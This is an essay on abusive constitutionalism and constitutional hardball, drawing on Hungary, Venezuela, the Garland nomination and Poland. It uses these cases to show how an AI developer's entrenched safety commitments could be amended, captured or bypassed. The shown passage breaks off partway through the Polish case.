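# Abusive constitutionalism and what it shows about entrenching AI safety commitments

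## What entrenchment is and how lawful erosion works

Abusive constitutionalism is the use of a constitution's own procedures for change to weaken the democracy it set up. The American legal scholar David Landau introduced the term in 2013, after elected leaders in several countries had used constitutional change to make themselves hard to remove. Some people want to protect AI companies' safety promises the way constitutions protect rights, and Landau's cases are evidence that such protection can fail.

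An AI developer might promise not to release a model with some dangerous ability until a particular safeguard is working. The promise would normally be part of a safety framework, the developer's published policy on which AI capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards they require. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is an example. The developer can usually rewrite its own policy, and it will be more tempted to if the safeguard proves slow or expensive, or if a competitor releases first. Someone might therefore propose locking the promise in, for example by requiring a three-quarters board vote or the consent of an independent trust to change it.

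Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules. The amendment rule lists who must agree before the entrenched text can change. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal academics discuss new scholarship, lists devices that national constitutions use, including supermajority votes, timing requirements and "eternity clauses" that shield a provision from repeal. An entrenched text also needs a guardian body to interpret and enforce it, which in a state is often a constitutional court. In a company, it might be the board or a trust with power over the board.

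Entrenchment of this kind stops a bare majority from deleting a provision's text, but it does much less against people who can meet the requirements for amendment, choose who enforces the provision, or leave the text in place and ignore it.

### Three accounts of lawful erosion

In *Abusive Constitutionalism*, Landau (2013) defined the term as "the use of mechanisms of constitutional change to erode the democratic order". The mechanisms were amendment and replacement, and his cases included Hungary, Egypt and Venezuela. He argued that military coups had fallen out of favour, so would-be autocrats instead made subtle constitutional changes to make themselves difficult to remove and to pack or disable the courts. Such regimes still hold elections and are not fully authoritarian, but they are much less democratic than before.

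Landau was pessimistic about the known defences, which he thought autocrats could easily avoid or democrats would struggle to use. One is militant democracy, the German idea that a democracy may restrict parties that aim to abolish it. Another is the doctrine of the unconstitutional constitutional amendment, under which a court may strike down an amendment because of its content, even if the legislature followed the correct procedure. A ban on antidemocratic parties is hard to use against a party that praises elections and wins them, and a doctrine about amendments is hard for a court to apply when an assembly writes a whole new constitution.

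Kim Lane Scheppele, a scholar of law and politics at Princeton University, focuses on the leader rather than the legal instrument. Her term "autocratic legalism", which took its best-known form in 2018, describes elected leaders who use their mandate and legal reform to remove the checks on their power. The warning sign is a sustained attack on the institutions meant to check the leader, even when the leader makes it in the voters' name. Scheppele distinguishes legalism, which requires only that lawmakers follow the rules for making laws, from constitutionalism, which also requires that a law's content respect the principles of a liberal order. An autocratic legalist follows the lawmaking rules but abandons those principles.

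She illustrates this with election law. American states draw voting districts for partisan advantage but must keep them nearly equal in population. Germany lets district populations stray up to 15 percent from the average, but its proportional representation brings the final result back into line with the national vote. A government that combines American partisan map-drawing with Germany's loose population limit, and leaves out both correctives, can steal an election. It can also name a respectable democracy that uses each rule, so checking the rules one at a time would miss the problem.

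Mark Tushnet's concept is older and asks for no autocrat at all. Tushnet (2004), in *Constitutional Hardball*, gave the practice three marks:

- Political actors do or argue something that standard constitutional doctrine can defend, if sometimes only barely.
- What they do is inconsistent with settled "pre-constitutional understandings", the assumptions that everyone in the system had taken for granted.
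- The stakes are extremely high: control over the national government as a whole.

According to Tushnet, people play hardball when they see a chance to transform the constitutional order permanently and believe a defeat would be just as lasting.

These ideas overlap, and writers often conflate them, but some cases fit only one. Poland fits Scheppele's idea but not Landau's original one, because its ruling party lacked the votes to amend the constitution, as Landau and Dixon (2020) point out in *Abusive Judicial Review*. The party reached similar ends by gaining control of the judiciary and passing ordinary laws. Hardball differs from both, since a party can play it without changing the constitutional text or planning to stay in office forever.

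### The Garland nomination

The US Senate's treatment of Merrick Garland is an almost pure example of hardball. A Supreme Court seat became vacant more than eleven months before Barack Obama left office. Obama nominated Garland, a federal judge, on March 16, 2016. Senate Republicans refused to give Garland a hearing and resolved to block any Obama nominee, which left the seat for Donald Trump to fill.

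Nobody amended or clearly violated the constitution. Fishkin and Pozen (2018), in *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball*, call the episode a classic example of constitutional hardball because the Senate by long-standing custom considers nominees in a timely way but has no clear legal obligation to do so. The absence of a legal breach strengthened the tactic by keeping the matter away from judges. The episode fits Tushnet's condition about stakes slightly less well, because one seat falls short of control of the national government, although it can decide which side has a majority on the Court.

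Fishkin and Pozen record the argument that the refusal did not even break with convention, since senators had stonewalled plenty of lower-court nominees before. *Narrative Hardball* (Fishkin, 2020) notes that four years later, Republicans pushed through Amy Coney Barrett's nomination to the same court when voting in a presidential election was already well under way. That makes the earlier blockade hard to read as following a general rule about election years.

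Fishkin and Pozen's larger claim is that American hardball is asymmetric. Both parties play it, often in answer to each other, but since at least the mid-1990s Republicans have done so more often and more aggressively. Bernstein (2018), in *Constitutional Hardball Yes, Asymmetric Not So Much*, accepts that Republicans have played hardball but disputes that they have done so more than Democrats. His examples of Democratic hardball include the Obama administration's nuclear agreement with Iran, which he says circumvented Congress, and the government shutdowns of the Reagan and first Bush years, when Democrats in Congress refused the president's budget demands. He also doubts that anyone can add up each party's hardball and compare the totals. For example, Democrats had denied Miguel Estrada a confirmation vote for an appeals court before Republicans denied Garland one. It is unclear whether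 Garland's case counts for more because the Supreme Court matters more, or Estrada's does because it came first and weakened the norm.

In *Hardball vs. Beanball*, Shugerman (2019) made the opposite objection, that the asymmetry is larger than Fishkin and Pozen allow. He wants a separate word, "beanball", for tactics that try to knock the opponent out of the game. In *Evaluating Constitutional Hardball*, Fishkin and Pozen (2019) replied to Bernstein that a practice can be reciprocal without being symmetrical, and pointed to evidence such as what politicians said about their own aims at the time. Their logic is stronger than Bernstein's. His older shutdowns show that Republicans did not invent the tactic in the 1990s, but the shutdowns predate the period in dispute, as he acknowledges.

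The dispute continues partly because no court rules on unwritten norms, so each side gives its own account of what the norm had been. If a company's safety policy rested on shared understandings that its binding text only partly covered, its critics would be in the same position.

### When a change counts as abusive

Landau's concept has expanded since 2013, mostly through his work with the Australian constitutional scholar Rosalind Dixon. Dixon and Landau (2022), in *Healing Liberal Democracies*, count ordinary legislation, judicial interpretation and the distortion of conventions among the tools of abuse. Without some limit, a definition that wide would include the Garland affair and much other rough politics.

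Landau and Dixon set the limit at what they call the democratic minimum core: free and fair elections among several parties, the political rights and freedoms that go with them, and basic institutional checks on the government. A change is abusive only if it significantly damages that core. They deliberately kept the baseline thin because democrats can disagree about richer ideals such as substantive equality or public deliberation, whereas rigging elections is wrong under almost any theory of democracy. By this test, a court ruling that favours one party is abusive only if it makes elections systematically unfair. The Garland blockade was plainly partisan, but it did not have that effect on its own.

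Dixon and Landau acknowledge that the baseline does not yield a list of forbidden changes, because the same change can wreck one system and leave another unharmed, depending on its context. Sometimes observers can't tell whether a change is harmful until afterwards. Court-packing is hard to classify for this reason. Governments in Venezuela and Poland used it to build courts that would approve whatever they did. In Ecuador, after a referendum in 2018, a temporary council removed all nine justices of the constitutional court, arguing that the previous president had chosen them to serve his own interests. Dixon and Landau think the council was right about the justices, but they concede that the line between packing a court and repairing one can be unclear.

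Because effects are so hard to judge, the definition of abuse relies heavily on intent, requiring that someone knowingly target the democratic core. Tushnet (2021), in *Review of Dixon and Landau's Abusive Constitutional Borrowing*, calls the appeal to intent a major conceptual advance but argues that nobody can apply it neutrally. His example is a party that wins an election on an ambitious programme of reform. It has a few years before the next vote, and the parties it has just beaten may still control the courts. It might in good faith try to speed up lawmaking, or to re-staff or bypass the bodies that can block it. An observer can infer almost nothing about its purpose from the fact that it followed the amendment procedure. Tushnet thinks people ultimately look at a government's policies to decide whether it is attacking democracy.

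That may go too far, since some evidence of bad faith does not depend on anyone's view of the policies. In an example Tushnet takes from Dixon and Landau, Nicaragua's Supreme Court extended President Daniel Ortega's time in office at a middle-of-the-night session announced only to the judges who supported him. But Tushnet is right that compliance with procedure proves little, and the same applies to companies. A developer that rewrites its safety framework may be correcting a threshold that turned out to measure nothing useful, or dropping a safeguard that became inconvenient. Its board could follow proper procedure in either case, and safety frameworks have no agreed minimum core to test the change against.

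### Braver's objection

Joshua Braver, a constitutional scholar, thinks the whole literature leans too far towards preserving the status quo. In *Putting "Abusive Constitutionalism" and Populism in Perspective* (2018), he agrees that leaders who invoke "the people" to write new constitutions can be dangerous, but he disagrees about the remedy. In Colombia, Venezuela and Bolivia, the legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to make radical changes by amendment, five times in Colombia alone, and citizens saw the legislators as tools of entrenched interests. The old constitutions did not provide for an elected constituent assembly, a body that voters choose to write a new constitution. Braver therefore argues that an illegal assembly was the only way out of the deadlock.

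Braver adds that Landau treats constitution-making as a way of preserving an order, but that the order in the Andes had kept indigenous people and workers down for centuries. Bolivia is Braver's best evidence. Landau said constitution-making there had gone wrong, yet conceded that the resulting constitution helped unify the country. Braver admits that the results were mixed across the region. The assemblies in Venezuela and Ecuador concentrated power in the president, while those in Bolivia and Colombia produced reasonable checks and balances.

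Landau (2018), in *The Trouble with Constituent Power in Latin America*, replied the next day. He wrote that he values legality because lawful procedures tend to force the parties to bargain, not for its own sake. He conceded the point about Colombia almost entirely. Its Supreme Court had held that only the legislature could amend the constitution and that even an amendment could not add another method, so a broad consensus for change had no lawful outlet.

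Venezuela's constitution, by contrast, already had a procedure for general reform, but President Hugo Chávez avoided it because it required the consent of a legislature that the opposition controlled. He instead called a referendum on electing an assembly under rules he had drafted, and his supporters won over 90 percent of the seats with just over 60 percent of the votes. Tushnet blames much of that imbalance on the opposition's boycott of the election, but even if that is right, the boycott does not explain why Chávez bypassed a procedure that was open to him.

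Landau argues that in Bolivia, a constitutional replacement clause adopted some years earlier gave the opposition a voice and plausibly kept President Evo Morales from writing the constitution alone. Politicians strained those rules and at points broke them, but the rules still seem to have done some good. The criticism that Landau leaves reformers with no workable defence fits the tone of his 2013 article better than it fits his later work. In *Constraining Constitutional Change*, Landau and Dixon (2015) examined limits on constitutional replacement in Venezuela, Bolivia and South Africa and concluded that the conditions for success were "demanding but not impossible".

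The two agree more than the titles of their posts suggest. Both want assemblies that include the opposition, and both take Colombia as evidence that an entrenched text can be too rigid. That case matters to anyone designing an entrenched rule, because when a rule leaves no lawful way to make a change that nearly everyone wants, people go around it, and whoever leads them may also make changes that lack such wide support.

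### Five routes around a lock

Dixon and Landau's tools can be sorted into five routes by what happens to the entrenched text and to the body that guards it.

- Amendment changes the text by satisfying the amendment rule. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government used a series of amendments to strengthen the presidency and to pack the Constitutional Court.
- Replacement puts a whole new text in place of the old one, amendment rule included, as Chávez's assembly did in 1999.
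- Capture means filling the guardian body with loyalists, or disabling it, so that it no longer checks those it should check. Cambodia is an extreme case: in 2017 its Supreme Court banned the only significant opposition party, as the ruling party wished.
- Reinterpretation changes what a rule requires while its words stay the same. Several Latin American high courts have done this to presidential term limits.
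- Non-application leaves a rule in force on paper while nobody acts on it. A country may keep its commitment to independent prosecution after the prosecutors who believed in it have left and loyalists have taken their desks.

Dixon and Landau count legislation separately, but it is usually a means to one of these. A statute that reorganises a court, for example, is a way to capture it.

The route a government takes depends on what it controls. Dixon and Landau argue that leaders with large legislative majorities tend to amend the constitution or pass laws, weaker ones rely on executive policy and bending conventions, and those who control judicial appointments use the courts. One route can also lead to another, since a captured court can reinterpret the constitution. Landau and Dixon distinguish a weak form of this, in which judges uphold what the government has done, from a strong form,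 in which judges dismantle constitutional checks themselves. After the opposition won Venezuela's legislature in 2015, the Supreme Court nullified the legislature's power in a series of decisions. A stricter amendment rule would not have helped there, because nobody was trying to amend the constitution.

Capturing the approvers can weaken an amendment rule without changing its wording. Suppose a change needs the consent of three approvers, each of whom lets a bad change through half the time. If they judge independently, all three will approve a bad change one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½). If one person appoints all three and they always vote alike, the bad change passes half the time.

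Even partial dependence among the approvers weakens the protection considerably. If the three vote as a bloc half the time and judge separately the rest of the time, a bad change passes with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ⅛ = 5/16, or about 31 percent. That is two and a half times the figure for independent approvers. An appointer who picks people for their willingness to say yes can push the chance towards certainty. The protection also depends on requiring all three to consent. If two votes out of three are enough, even fully independent approvers pass the bad change half the time, the same rate as a single approver.

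The same multiplication also makes good changes less likely to pass. Three independent approvers who each accept a sound reform 80 percent of the time will all accept it only about 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If they always vote the same way, it passes 80 percent of the time. Tushnet's impatient reformers, looking for a way past the courts, could cite that difference in good faith.

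## Hungary: a constitution rewritten with one two-thirds vote

In 2010, Hungary's single-chamber parliament could change the constitution on its own by a two-thirds vote, or 258 of its 386 members. That April, Viktor Orbán's conservative party Fidesz and its small ally, the Christian Democrats, won 263 seats, five more than they needed.

The two-thirds vote was almost the only obstacle to amendment. Kovács and Tóth (2011) explain in *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation* that every provision could be amended, without a referendum or a second vote after the next election. The two-thirds majority that could rewrite the constitution also chose many of the people who would enforce it, including the Constitutional Court's judges, the chief justice of the Supreme Court and the ombudsmen.

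Fidesz had won 53 percent of the vote, which the electoral system turned into 68 percent of the seats, just over two-thirds. Of the 386 members, 176 came from single-member districts, where only the winner gets a seat, and the party-list seats only partly corrected the resulting imbalance.

The people who designed this system in 1989 had expected a two-thirds majority to normally include some of the opposition, because they planned for several parties and coalition governments. *The Evolution and Gestalt of the Hungarian Constitution* (Halmai, 2018) describes how the Communist party and the opposition negotiated a thorough revision of the 1949 constitution while neither could be sure of winning the first free election. They also treated their work as provisional. In the preamble to *The Constitution of the Republic of Hungary*, parliament established the text only "until the country's new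 Constitution is adopted".

One government before Orbán's had the votes to write a new constitution alone. A coalition of Socialists and liberals held more than two-thirds of the seats from 1994 to 1998, but by Halmai's account it restrained itself. Its drafting committee could adopt a proposal only if five of the six parties in parliament backed it; otherwise, the existing provision stayed. The draft still failed in the summer of 1996, when part of the Socialist party refused to vote for it.

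### The four-fifths clause

That coalition left a safeguard in the constitution. Article 24(5) required four-fifths of parliament to approve the resolution on how to prepare a new constitution. That meant 309 of 386 members, so Fidesz and its ally would have needed 46 votes from other parties.

On 5 July 2010, parliament removed this requirement by repealing Article 24(5) through a constitutional amendment, which needed only a two-thirds vote. The clause set a high threshold for the resolution but none for its own repeal, so the general amendment rule applied to it.

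Kovács and Tóth record the political theorist Andrew Arato's objection that a two-thirds majority cannot change what only a four-fifths majority can change. Otherwise the four-fifths requirement protects nothing, since a two-thirds majority can delete it first and then do as it likes. Arato is surely right about the clause's purpose, but its wording supports his reading less clearly, and nobody managed to enforce it.

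Drafters can close this gap by adding a sentence that says the entrenching clause itself can be changed only by a four-fifths vote. It is unclear how much this would have helped in Hungary. The clause covered only the preparation of a new constitution, so even with that protection, Fidesz could have kept the old constitution and amended it beyond recognition. Fidesz had already begun amending it, and Kovács and Tóth count ten changes within half a year.

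### From July 2010 to March 2013

Fidesz changed how Constitutional Court judges were nominated the same summer. Under the old rule, a committee with one member from each parliamentary party nominated the judges, so a candidate usually needed some opposition support. A 2010 amendment gave parties committee seats in proportion to their strength in parliament, which let the governing parties nominate judges alone. In 2011 parliament also enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. According to The Orange Files' *The Constitutional Court*, the governing alliance eventually nominated all 15 sitting judges by itself and elected 11 of them without any opposition votes.

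The enlargement of the court was easy to defend. From 2012 individuals could complain to it about the rulings of ordinary courts, which it could not review before, and a heavier caseload is a normal reason to appoint more judges. But at the same time individuals lost the right, held since 1989, to challenge any law without showing that it affected them. The great majority of the court's early cases had come from such challenges.

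Parliament cut the court's jurisdiction after a dispute over one tax. In 2010 it imposed a 98 percent tax on large public-sector severance payments, including payments people had already received. The court struck down the retroactive part. That November parliament amended the constitution so that the court could no longer review most laws on taxes and the budget, and then passed the tax again. Telex, in *Hungarian Parliament passes law ousting Orbán-allied president* (2026), calls the restriction retaliation. The rights the court had applied were still in the constitution, but the court could no longer enforce most of them in tax cases.

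Parliament then replaced the constitution. On 18 April 2011, it adopted the Fundamental Law by 262 votes to 44 with one abstention, as D&T reported in *New constitution passed* (2011). The Socialists and the green party LMP boycotted both the drafting and the vote. *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary* (2018) argues that the content was revolutionary, because it replaced a liberal system with an illiberal one, but that the procedure was not, because parliament had largely followed the old constitution's rules. This is close to Scheppele's distinction between legalism and constitutionalism.

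When the Fundamental Law took effect on 1 January 2012, the retirement age for ordinary judges dropped from 70 to 62. Hungarian judges are promoted over a long career, so the oldest often ran the courts. Forcing them out opened nearly half of the lower-court presidencies to new appointees. The EU's highest court later ruled against the measure.

The government took about three years to capture the Constitutional Court, and until then the court ruled against it on important matters. In December 2012 the court annulled much of the Transitional Provisions, a separate document that parliament had passed alongside the Fundamental Law and declared to be part of it. The court objected on the formal ground that parliament could not add lasting rules to the constitution through a side document.

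Parliament responded in March 2013 with the Fourth Amendment, which moved such rules into the constitution. The amendment also gave constitutional backing to policies that the court had rejected in ordinary laws. For example, it let parliament decide which religious communities count as churches and allowed bans on sleeping rough. The governing parties did not reverse every defeat. The Hungarian government's account of the amendment pointed out that they had complied with a January 2013 ruling against voter registration.

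The Fourth Amendment also limited the court to reviewing whether parliament had followed the correct procedure in passing later amendments, not their content. The court could therefore no longer use the doctrine of the unconstitutional constitutional amendment, one of the defences that Landau had doubted. A two-thirds majority could overturn any ruling by writing the opposite into the constitution.

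### Locks for the next government

Fidesz also prepared for the day it would lose an election, mainly through cardinal laws and long terms of office. Cardinal laws are statutes that parliament can pass or change only by a two-thirds vote. This requirement predated Orbán's government. Negotiators in 1989 applied it to laws on fundamental rights and the structure of government, so that no government could change them without the opposition. In 1990 the largest governing and opposition parties agreed to shorten the list of laws that needed two-thirds considerably.

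Fidesz extended the two-thirds requirement to everyday policy. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*, counts around 35 areas that the Fundamental Law reserved for cardinal laws, including family policy and taxation. A later government could win 55 percent of the seats by promising tax reform and then be unable to pass it.

The two-thirds threshold was the same one both sides had accepted in 1989, when neither knew which of them would govern. In 2011 one side wrote it while already holding two-thirds of the seats, and so protected its own policies from rivals who seemed unlikely to win that many.

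Long terms protected its appointees in a similar way. The chief prosecutor's term rose from six years to nine, and that of Constitutional Court judges from nine to twelve. The president of the Supreme Court and the head of the national office that administers the courts also received nine-year terms. Parliaments last four years, so someone appointed in 2010 for nine years would normally stay through the next two elections.

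Kovács and Tóth noticed a further precaution in the rules on the chief prosecutor, whose election now required two-thirds of parliament instead of a simple majority. If parliament could not reach two-thirds for a successor in 2019, the incumbent, Péter Polt, would stay in office. A new majority that rejected Fidesz's choice but lacked two-thirds would therefore be unable to replace him. Polt held the post until 2025 and then became president of the Constitutional Court.

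The strongest constraint on a new government may have been the budget rules. The law firm CMS explains in *Hungarian government proposes constitutional amendments* that parliament could adopt a budget only with the approval of a three-member Fiscal Council. The council could refuse if the budget would raise public debt above 50 percent of GDP, or increase it when it was already above that level. Gizińska adds that the president could dissolve parliament if it had not passed a budget by the end of March. In principle, three holdover council members and a holdover president could therefore have blocked a new government's budget and then forced another election.

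For a while these rules constrained Fidesz too. It lost its two-thirds majority in by-elections in 2015, and in November 2016 it needed LMP's votes to fill four seats on the Constitutional Court.

### Venezuela, 1999

Hugo Chávez started from a weaker position than Orbán because he did not control the legislature. He had to go around the existing procedure by using a constituent assembly elected under rules he set. That assembly strengthened the presidency and abolished the senate, which had been an important check on the president.

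The electoral rule Orbán inherited was enough to give his party two-thirds of the seats in 2010, so he did not need a new one. The figures for these votes, and for two later Hungarian elections, show how much a party's share of seats can differ from its share of the vote.

| Election | Winner | Share of votes | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, constituent assembly, 1999 | Chávez's supporters | about 60% | about 95% |
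| Hungary, 2010 | Fidesz and Christian Democrats | 53% | 68% |
| Hungary, 2022 | Fidesz and Christian Democrats | 54% | 68% |
| Hungary, 2026 | Tisza | 54% | 70% |

None of these winners received two-thirds of the vote. A four-fifths threshold would have stopped the Hungarian winners from acting alone, but even a nine-tenths threshold would have made no difference in Chávez's assembly, because Chávez himself had written the rule for allocating its seats. How much protection a supermajority requirement gives depends on how the members of the voting body get their seats.

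### The same majority in other hands

On 12 April 2026, Fidesz lost to Tisza, a new centre-right party led by Péter Magyar. In *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, the legal scholar Wojciech Sadurski (2026) notes that the result closely mirrored the previous election. In 2022, Fidesz won 68 percent of the seats with 54 percent of the vote. This time Tisza won 70 percent of the seats with 54 percent of the vote, while Fidesz won only 26 percent of the seats with 38 percent of the vote. Sadurski blames an electoral system that gives the winner an immense bonus. Orbán's government had designed that system, which now gave his opponents the power to undo his constitution.

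Parliament has had 199 seats since 2014, so an amendment takes 133 votes. The new majority first used this power on 15 June, when it passed the sixteenth amendment to the Fundamental Law by 135 votes to 50, with six abstentions. Bayer (2026) reports in *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn* that the amendment bars anyone who has led the government for a total of eight years from becoming prime minister. Orbán had led it for twenty years, from 1998 to 2002 and from 2010 to 2026.

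Critics called the limit "Lex Orbán", a retroactive law aimed at one man, although it will eventually apply to Magyar as well. *Lex Orbán Passed in Hungarian Parliament*, in The European Conservative, quotes Orbán's complaint that the amendment was about him. The same amendment dissolved the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's opponents regarded as a tool for intimidating critics.

A much broader amendment followed. Magyar announced it on 22 June under the name "Operation Cleansing Fire", and the public had five days to comment. Parliament passed the 17th Amendment on 13 July by 139 votes to 6. Fidesz and the Christian Democrats boycotted the vote, and the far-right party Mi Hazánk voted against. It made these main changes:

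- President Tamás Sulyok's term would end the day after the amendment took effect. Parliament would elect a successor to serve until a new constitution was in force, or for five years at most.
- Constitutional judges would again retire at 70, which removed four of the fifteen, including Polt. New terms would last nine years, and the judges would elect their own president.
- The Constitutional Court regained its power to review tax and budget laws.
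- Taxation, public finances, state assets and sales of farmland no longer required cardinal laws, and the Fiscal Council lost its veto.
- Nobody who had already served twelve years in parliament could stand for it again.
- A new office would trace and recover public assets that people had acquired or used unlawfully.

Hungary had previously required constitutional judges to retire at 70, and Telex reports that Fidesz abolished the limit in 2013 because several of its own appointees were about to reach it. Each government changed the rule when doing so suited its plans for the court.

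Sulyok had five days to sign. He could have sent the amendment to the Constitutional Court, but the judges could examine only the procedure. When Fidesz controlled parliament, it had used the Fourth Amendment to end their power to review an amendment's content, and its own president now needed that review. Tisza said it would impeach him if he refused to sign. He signed on Saturday, 18 July, and left office the next day. He said he had no choice because he respected the letter of the law, according to the Irish Times article *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026).

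### Was the repair legitimate?

The government argued that even with two-thirds of parliament, it could not govern properly while Orbán's appointees held offices with the power to obstruct it. Magyar said Sulyok had failed to stand up to Orbán's antidemocratic measures and had acted as his puppet. Magyar had promised throughout the campaign to remove such officials, and Gizińska reports that around 70 percent of respondents supported Sulyok's removal. He also denied that the amendment would let future majorities dismiss whomever they liked, describing it as a remedy for a situation that would not recur.

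In *Hungary* (2026), Human Rights Watch warned before the vote that the amendment was rushed and that the plans to remove the president and the head of the Constitutional Court lacked due process safeguards. bne IntelliNews, in *Magyar's constitutional overhaul tests Hungary's path from Orbán era*, also quotes Human Rights Watch as saying that the new government had a mandate to repair the damage done under the old system.

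Sadurski worries about the method. He thinks Magyar has chosen to use Fidesz's own supermajority tactics against it, and he leaves open whether that will be good for Hungarian democracy. He also doubts how much the size of the victory proves, since a large part of it came from the electoral system. That weakens the government's appeal to its two-thirds mandate, which is uncomfortably similar to Orbán's 2010 claim of a "revolution at the voting booths". Tisza did at least tell voters beforehand that it would remove the president, whereas Fidesz had not campaigned in 2010 on writing a new constitution.

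Some of the most useful criticism came from people who wanted the old system gone. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) are lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, they think Sulyok's conduct could justify his removal, but object that the government removed him in a one-sentence "miscellaneous" provision and explained it only by a vague reference to the voters' authorisation.

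They wanted the government to go further on the Constitutional Court. An age limit removes judges because of their age, but the problem was how Fidesz had appointed them. Their proposal was to end the term of every judge whom one party had chosen without meaningful opposition involvement, and to give today's opposition a real part in choosing the replacements. More judges would have lost their seats than under the age limit.

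The lawyers object most sharply to the twelve-year limit on members of parliament, which appeared without prior debate and harms the opposition far more than Tisza. Gizińska counts 22 of Fidesz's 52 members who cannot stand again, while Telex says the limit bars most of the joint group of Fidesz and the Christian Democrats. Tisza is a new party, and its members who first entered parliament in 2026 can stay until about 2038. Gergely Gulyás, who resigned as leader of the Fidesz group over the rule, said that those in power would now decide whom people could vote for.

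Gulyás has a point. By Landau and Dixon's test of the democratic minimum core, a rule about who may stand for election is more serious than the removal of a largely ceremonial president, and restoring the rule of law did not require this rule. His broader claim that Fidesz had never attempted anything similar in sixteen years is much less convincing, because Fidesz had used a constitutional change to force a generation of judges out of office early.

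Critics also fear the precedent. Gizińska writes that any future government with a constitutional majority could now shorten officials' terms in the same way. The amendment rule already allowed this before July 2026, but the precedent may make politicians more willing to do it, and make Tisza's objections less convincing if somebody did it to its own appointees.

Much of the amendment does work against entrenchment, since it gave the court and the judges more independence and let future governments change tax law by simple majority. The new asset recovery office is harder to reconcile with that, because parliament elects its leaders by a two-thirds vote for six-year terms. Tisza can therefore fill the posts alone, and its appointees can remain in office after it leaves government.

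The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Draft 17th Amendment to the Fundamental Law* (2026) gave a practical reason for following procedure closely: officials who had helped dismantle the rule of law could otherwise use procedural arguments to obstruct its restoration. The consultation lasted only five days, which gave them such an argument, although Sulyok eventually signed.

### One key for every lock

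Fidesz used the 1989 settlement's own amendment rule to destroy it, and sixteen years later Tisza used nearly the same rule to take apart Orbán's settlement. The cardinal laws, long terms and budget veto were separate obstacles on paper, but they all rested on the Fundamental Law, which 133 votes could change. A party that reached that threshold once did not need to tackle each one separately.

Orbán's locks would probably have held against a winner with 120 seats. Such a government could have passed ordinary laws, but the president, the court, the chief prosecutor and about 35 policy areas would have stayed beyond its reach. Poland's post-2023 government, which took office without the votes to amend the constitution, has had a much harder time undoing its predecessor's work.

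With two-thirds of parliament in 2011, Fidesz could have written a four-fifths threshold for amendments into the Fundamental Law and protected that clause from repeal by a smaller majority. Tisza's 70 percent would then have been too small to amend it. Fidesz's reasons for not doing this can only be guessed at, but one likely reason is that it wanted to keep amending the constitution itself. It did so fifteen times before it lost power, and a party that keeps its constitution easy to amend leaves its successors able to do the same.

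The effect of a stricter amendment rule would have depended on when it was adopted. If the old constitution had required four-fifths for every amendment, Fidesz could not have rewritten it alone in 2010. But had Fidesz introduced that requirement a year later, its opponents could not have lawfully undone the changes without its consent. Requiring a second vote after the next election might have helped less than it seems, because Fidesz won two-thirds again in 2014, under election rules it had written in the meantime.

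The repeal of Article 24(5) has the most direct counterpart in a company. Suppose an AI developer's safety framework says its safeguards can't be weakened unless an independent trust consents, but the board can delete that requirement by itself. The trust then has a veto only as long as the board allows it.

### The promised constitution

Magyar has promised that the next constitution will have broader support than the last. In September 2026 he said parliament would adopt it before its term ends in 2030 and voters would have to confirm it in a referendum. On 4 December the government published a draft law on the process, open for comment until 15 January. A 40-member body would help the government prepare the text (Molnár 2026, *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*). The governing party would nominate ten members, the opposition groups in parliament six,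 and parties outside parliament four. Civil groups that work on the rule of law would nominate seven, law faculties and research institutions ten, and the bar association, the National Judicial Council and the chief prosecutor one each. Magyar expects the work to take about a year.

The governing party would thus nominate only a quarter of the body. But the body's role is to assist, and as Fazekas and colleagues note, the present rules let Tisza adopt a new constitution alone. The draft law resembles the 1994 coalition's self-restraint because a majority large enough to act by itself is promising not to, and could later undo that promise.

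A referendum would be a stronger constraint because it would count voters instead of seats, but it might also fail for that reason, as Bódog (2026) noted in October in *A Miniszterelnökség szerint tudják tartani az ígéretet*. Magyar Nemzet, a newspaper sympathetic to Fidesz, argues in *Az ellenzék tehet keresztbe Magyar Péter alkotmányozási terveinek* (2026) that nothing guarantees a broad public dialogue and that the vote could easily be invalid under the present rules. The Fundamental Law made a referendum valid only if more than half of all eligible voters cast a valid vote, and Orbán's own referendum on migrant quotas fell short in 2016.

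Even if a referendum approves a new constitution, the next party to win 54 percent of the vote could rewrite it if amendments still require only two-thirds of a single chamber and the electoral system keeps its bonus for the winner.

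## Poland: a constitutional court captured without amending the constitution

To amend Poland's constitution, a government needs two-thirds of the votes in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, and an absolute majority in the Senate. Changes to the articles on sovereignty, personal freedoms and the amendment procedure can also involve a referendum, according to IndexMundi's *Poland Constitution*. If all 460 deputies vote, two-thirds is 307. The national-conservative party Law and Justice (PiS) won 235 seats in October 2015 and again in 2019. It lacked the votes to amend the constitution throughout its eight years in government, but a little over a year after it took office, its candidate was running the court that interprets the constitution.

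The Sejm threshold was no higher than Hungary's. PiS fell short because it had won far fewer votes than Fidesz had in 2010, even though the electoral system gave it a proportionally larger bonus. PiS won 51 percent of the seats with 38 percent of the vote, or 1.36 times its vote share, compared with 1.28 times for Fidesz and its ally. A party with Fidesz's 53 percent might well have cleared the Polish threshold.

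The constitution protects the Constitutional Tribunal in some detail. In the Polish Senate's English edition, Article 194 gives it 15 judges, whom the Sejm chooses individually for single nine-year terms, and Article 190 makes its rulings final. Because the number of judges is fixed, PiS could not enlarge the court as Fidesz had done. But Article 197 leaves the tribunal's organisation and procedure to statute. PiS could pass statutes with a simple majority, and President Andrzej Duda, whom it had backed, was willing to sign them.

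### Two sets of five judges

The first questionable move came from PiS's opponents. Civic Platform, the centrist party then in government, was finishing a new law on the tribunal, meant to speed up its cases and open up the choice of judges. *The Constitutional Crisis in Poland 2015* (Szuleka, Wolny and Szwed 2016), a report for the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, traces the crisis to a transitional provision in that law. The provision set a deadline for nominating successors to all five judges whose terms would end that year. It appeared in a Sejm committee on 12 May 2015, two days after Duda had narrowly led the first round of the presidential election.

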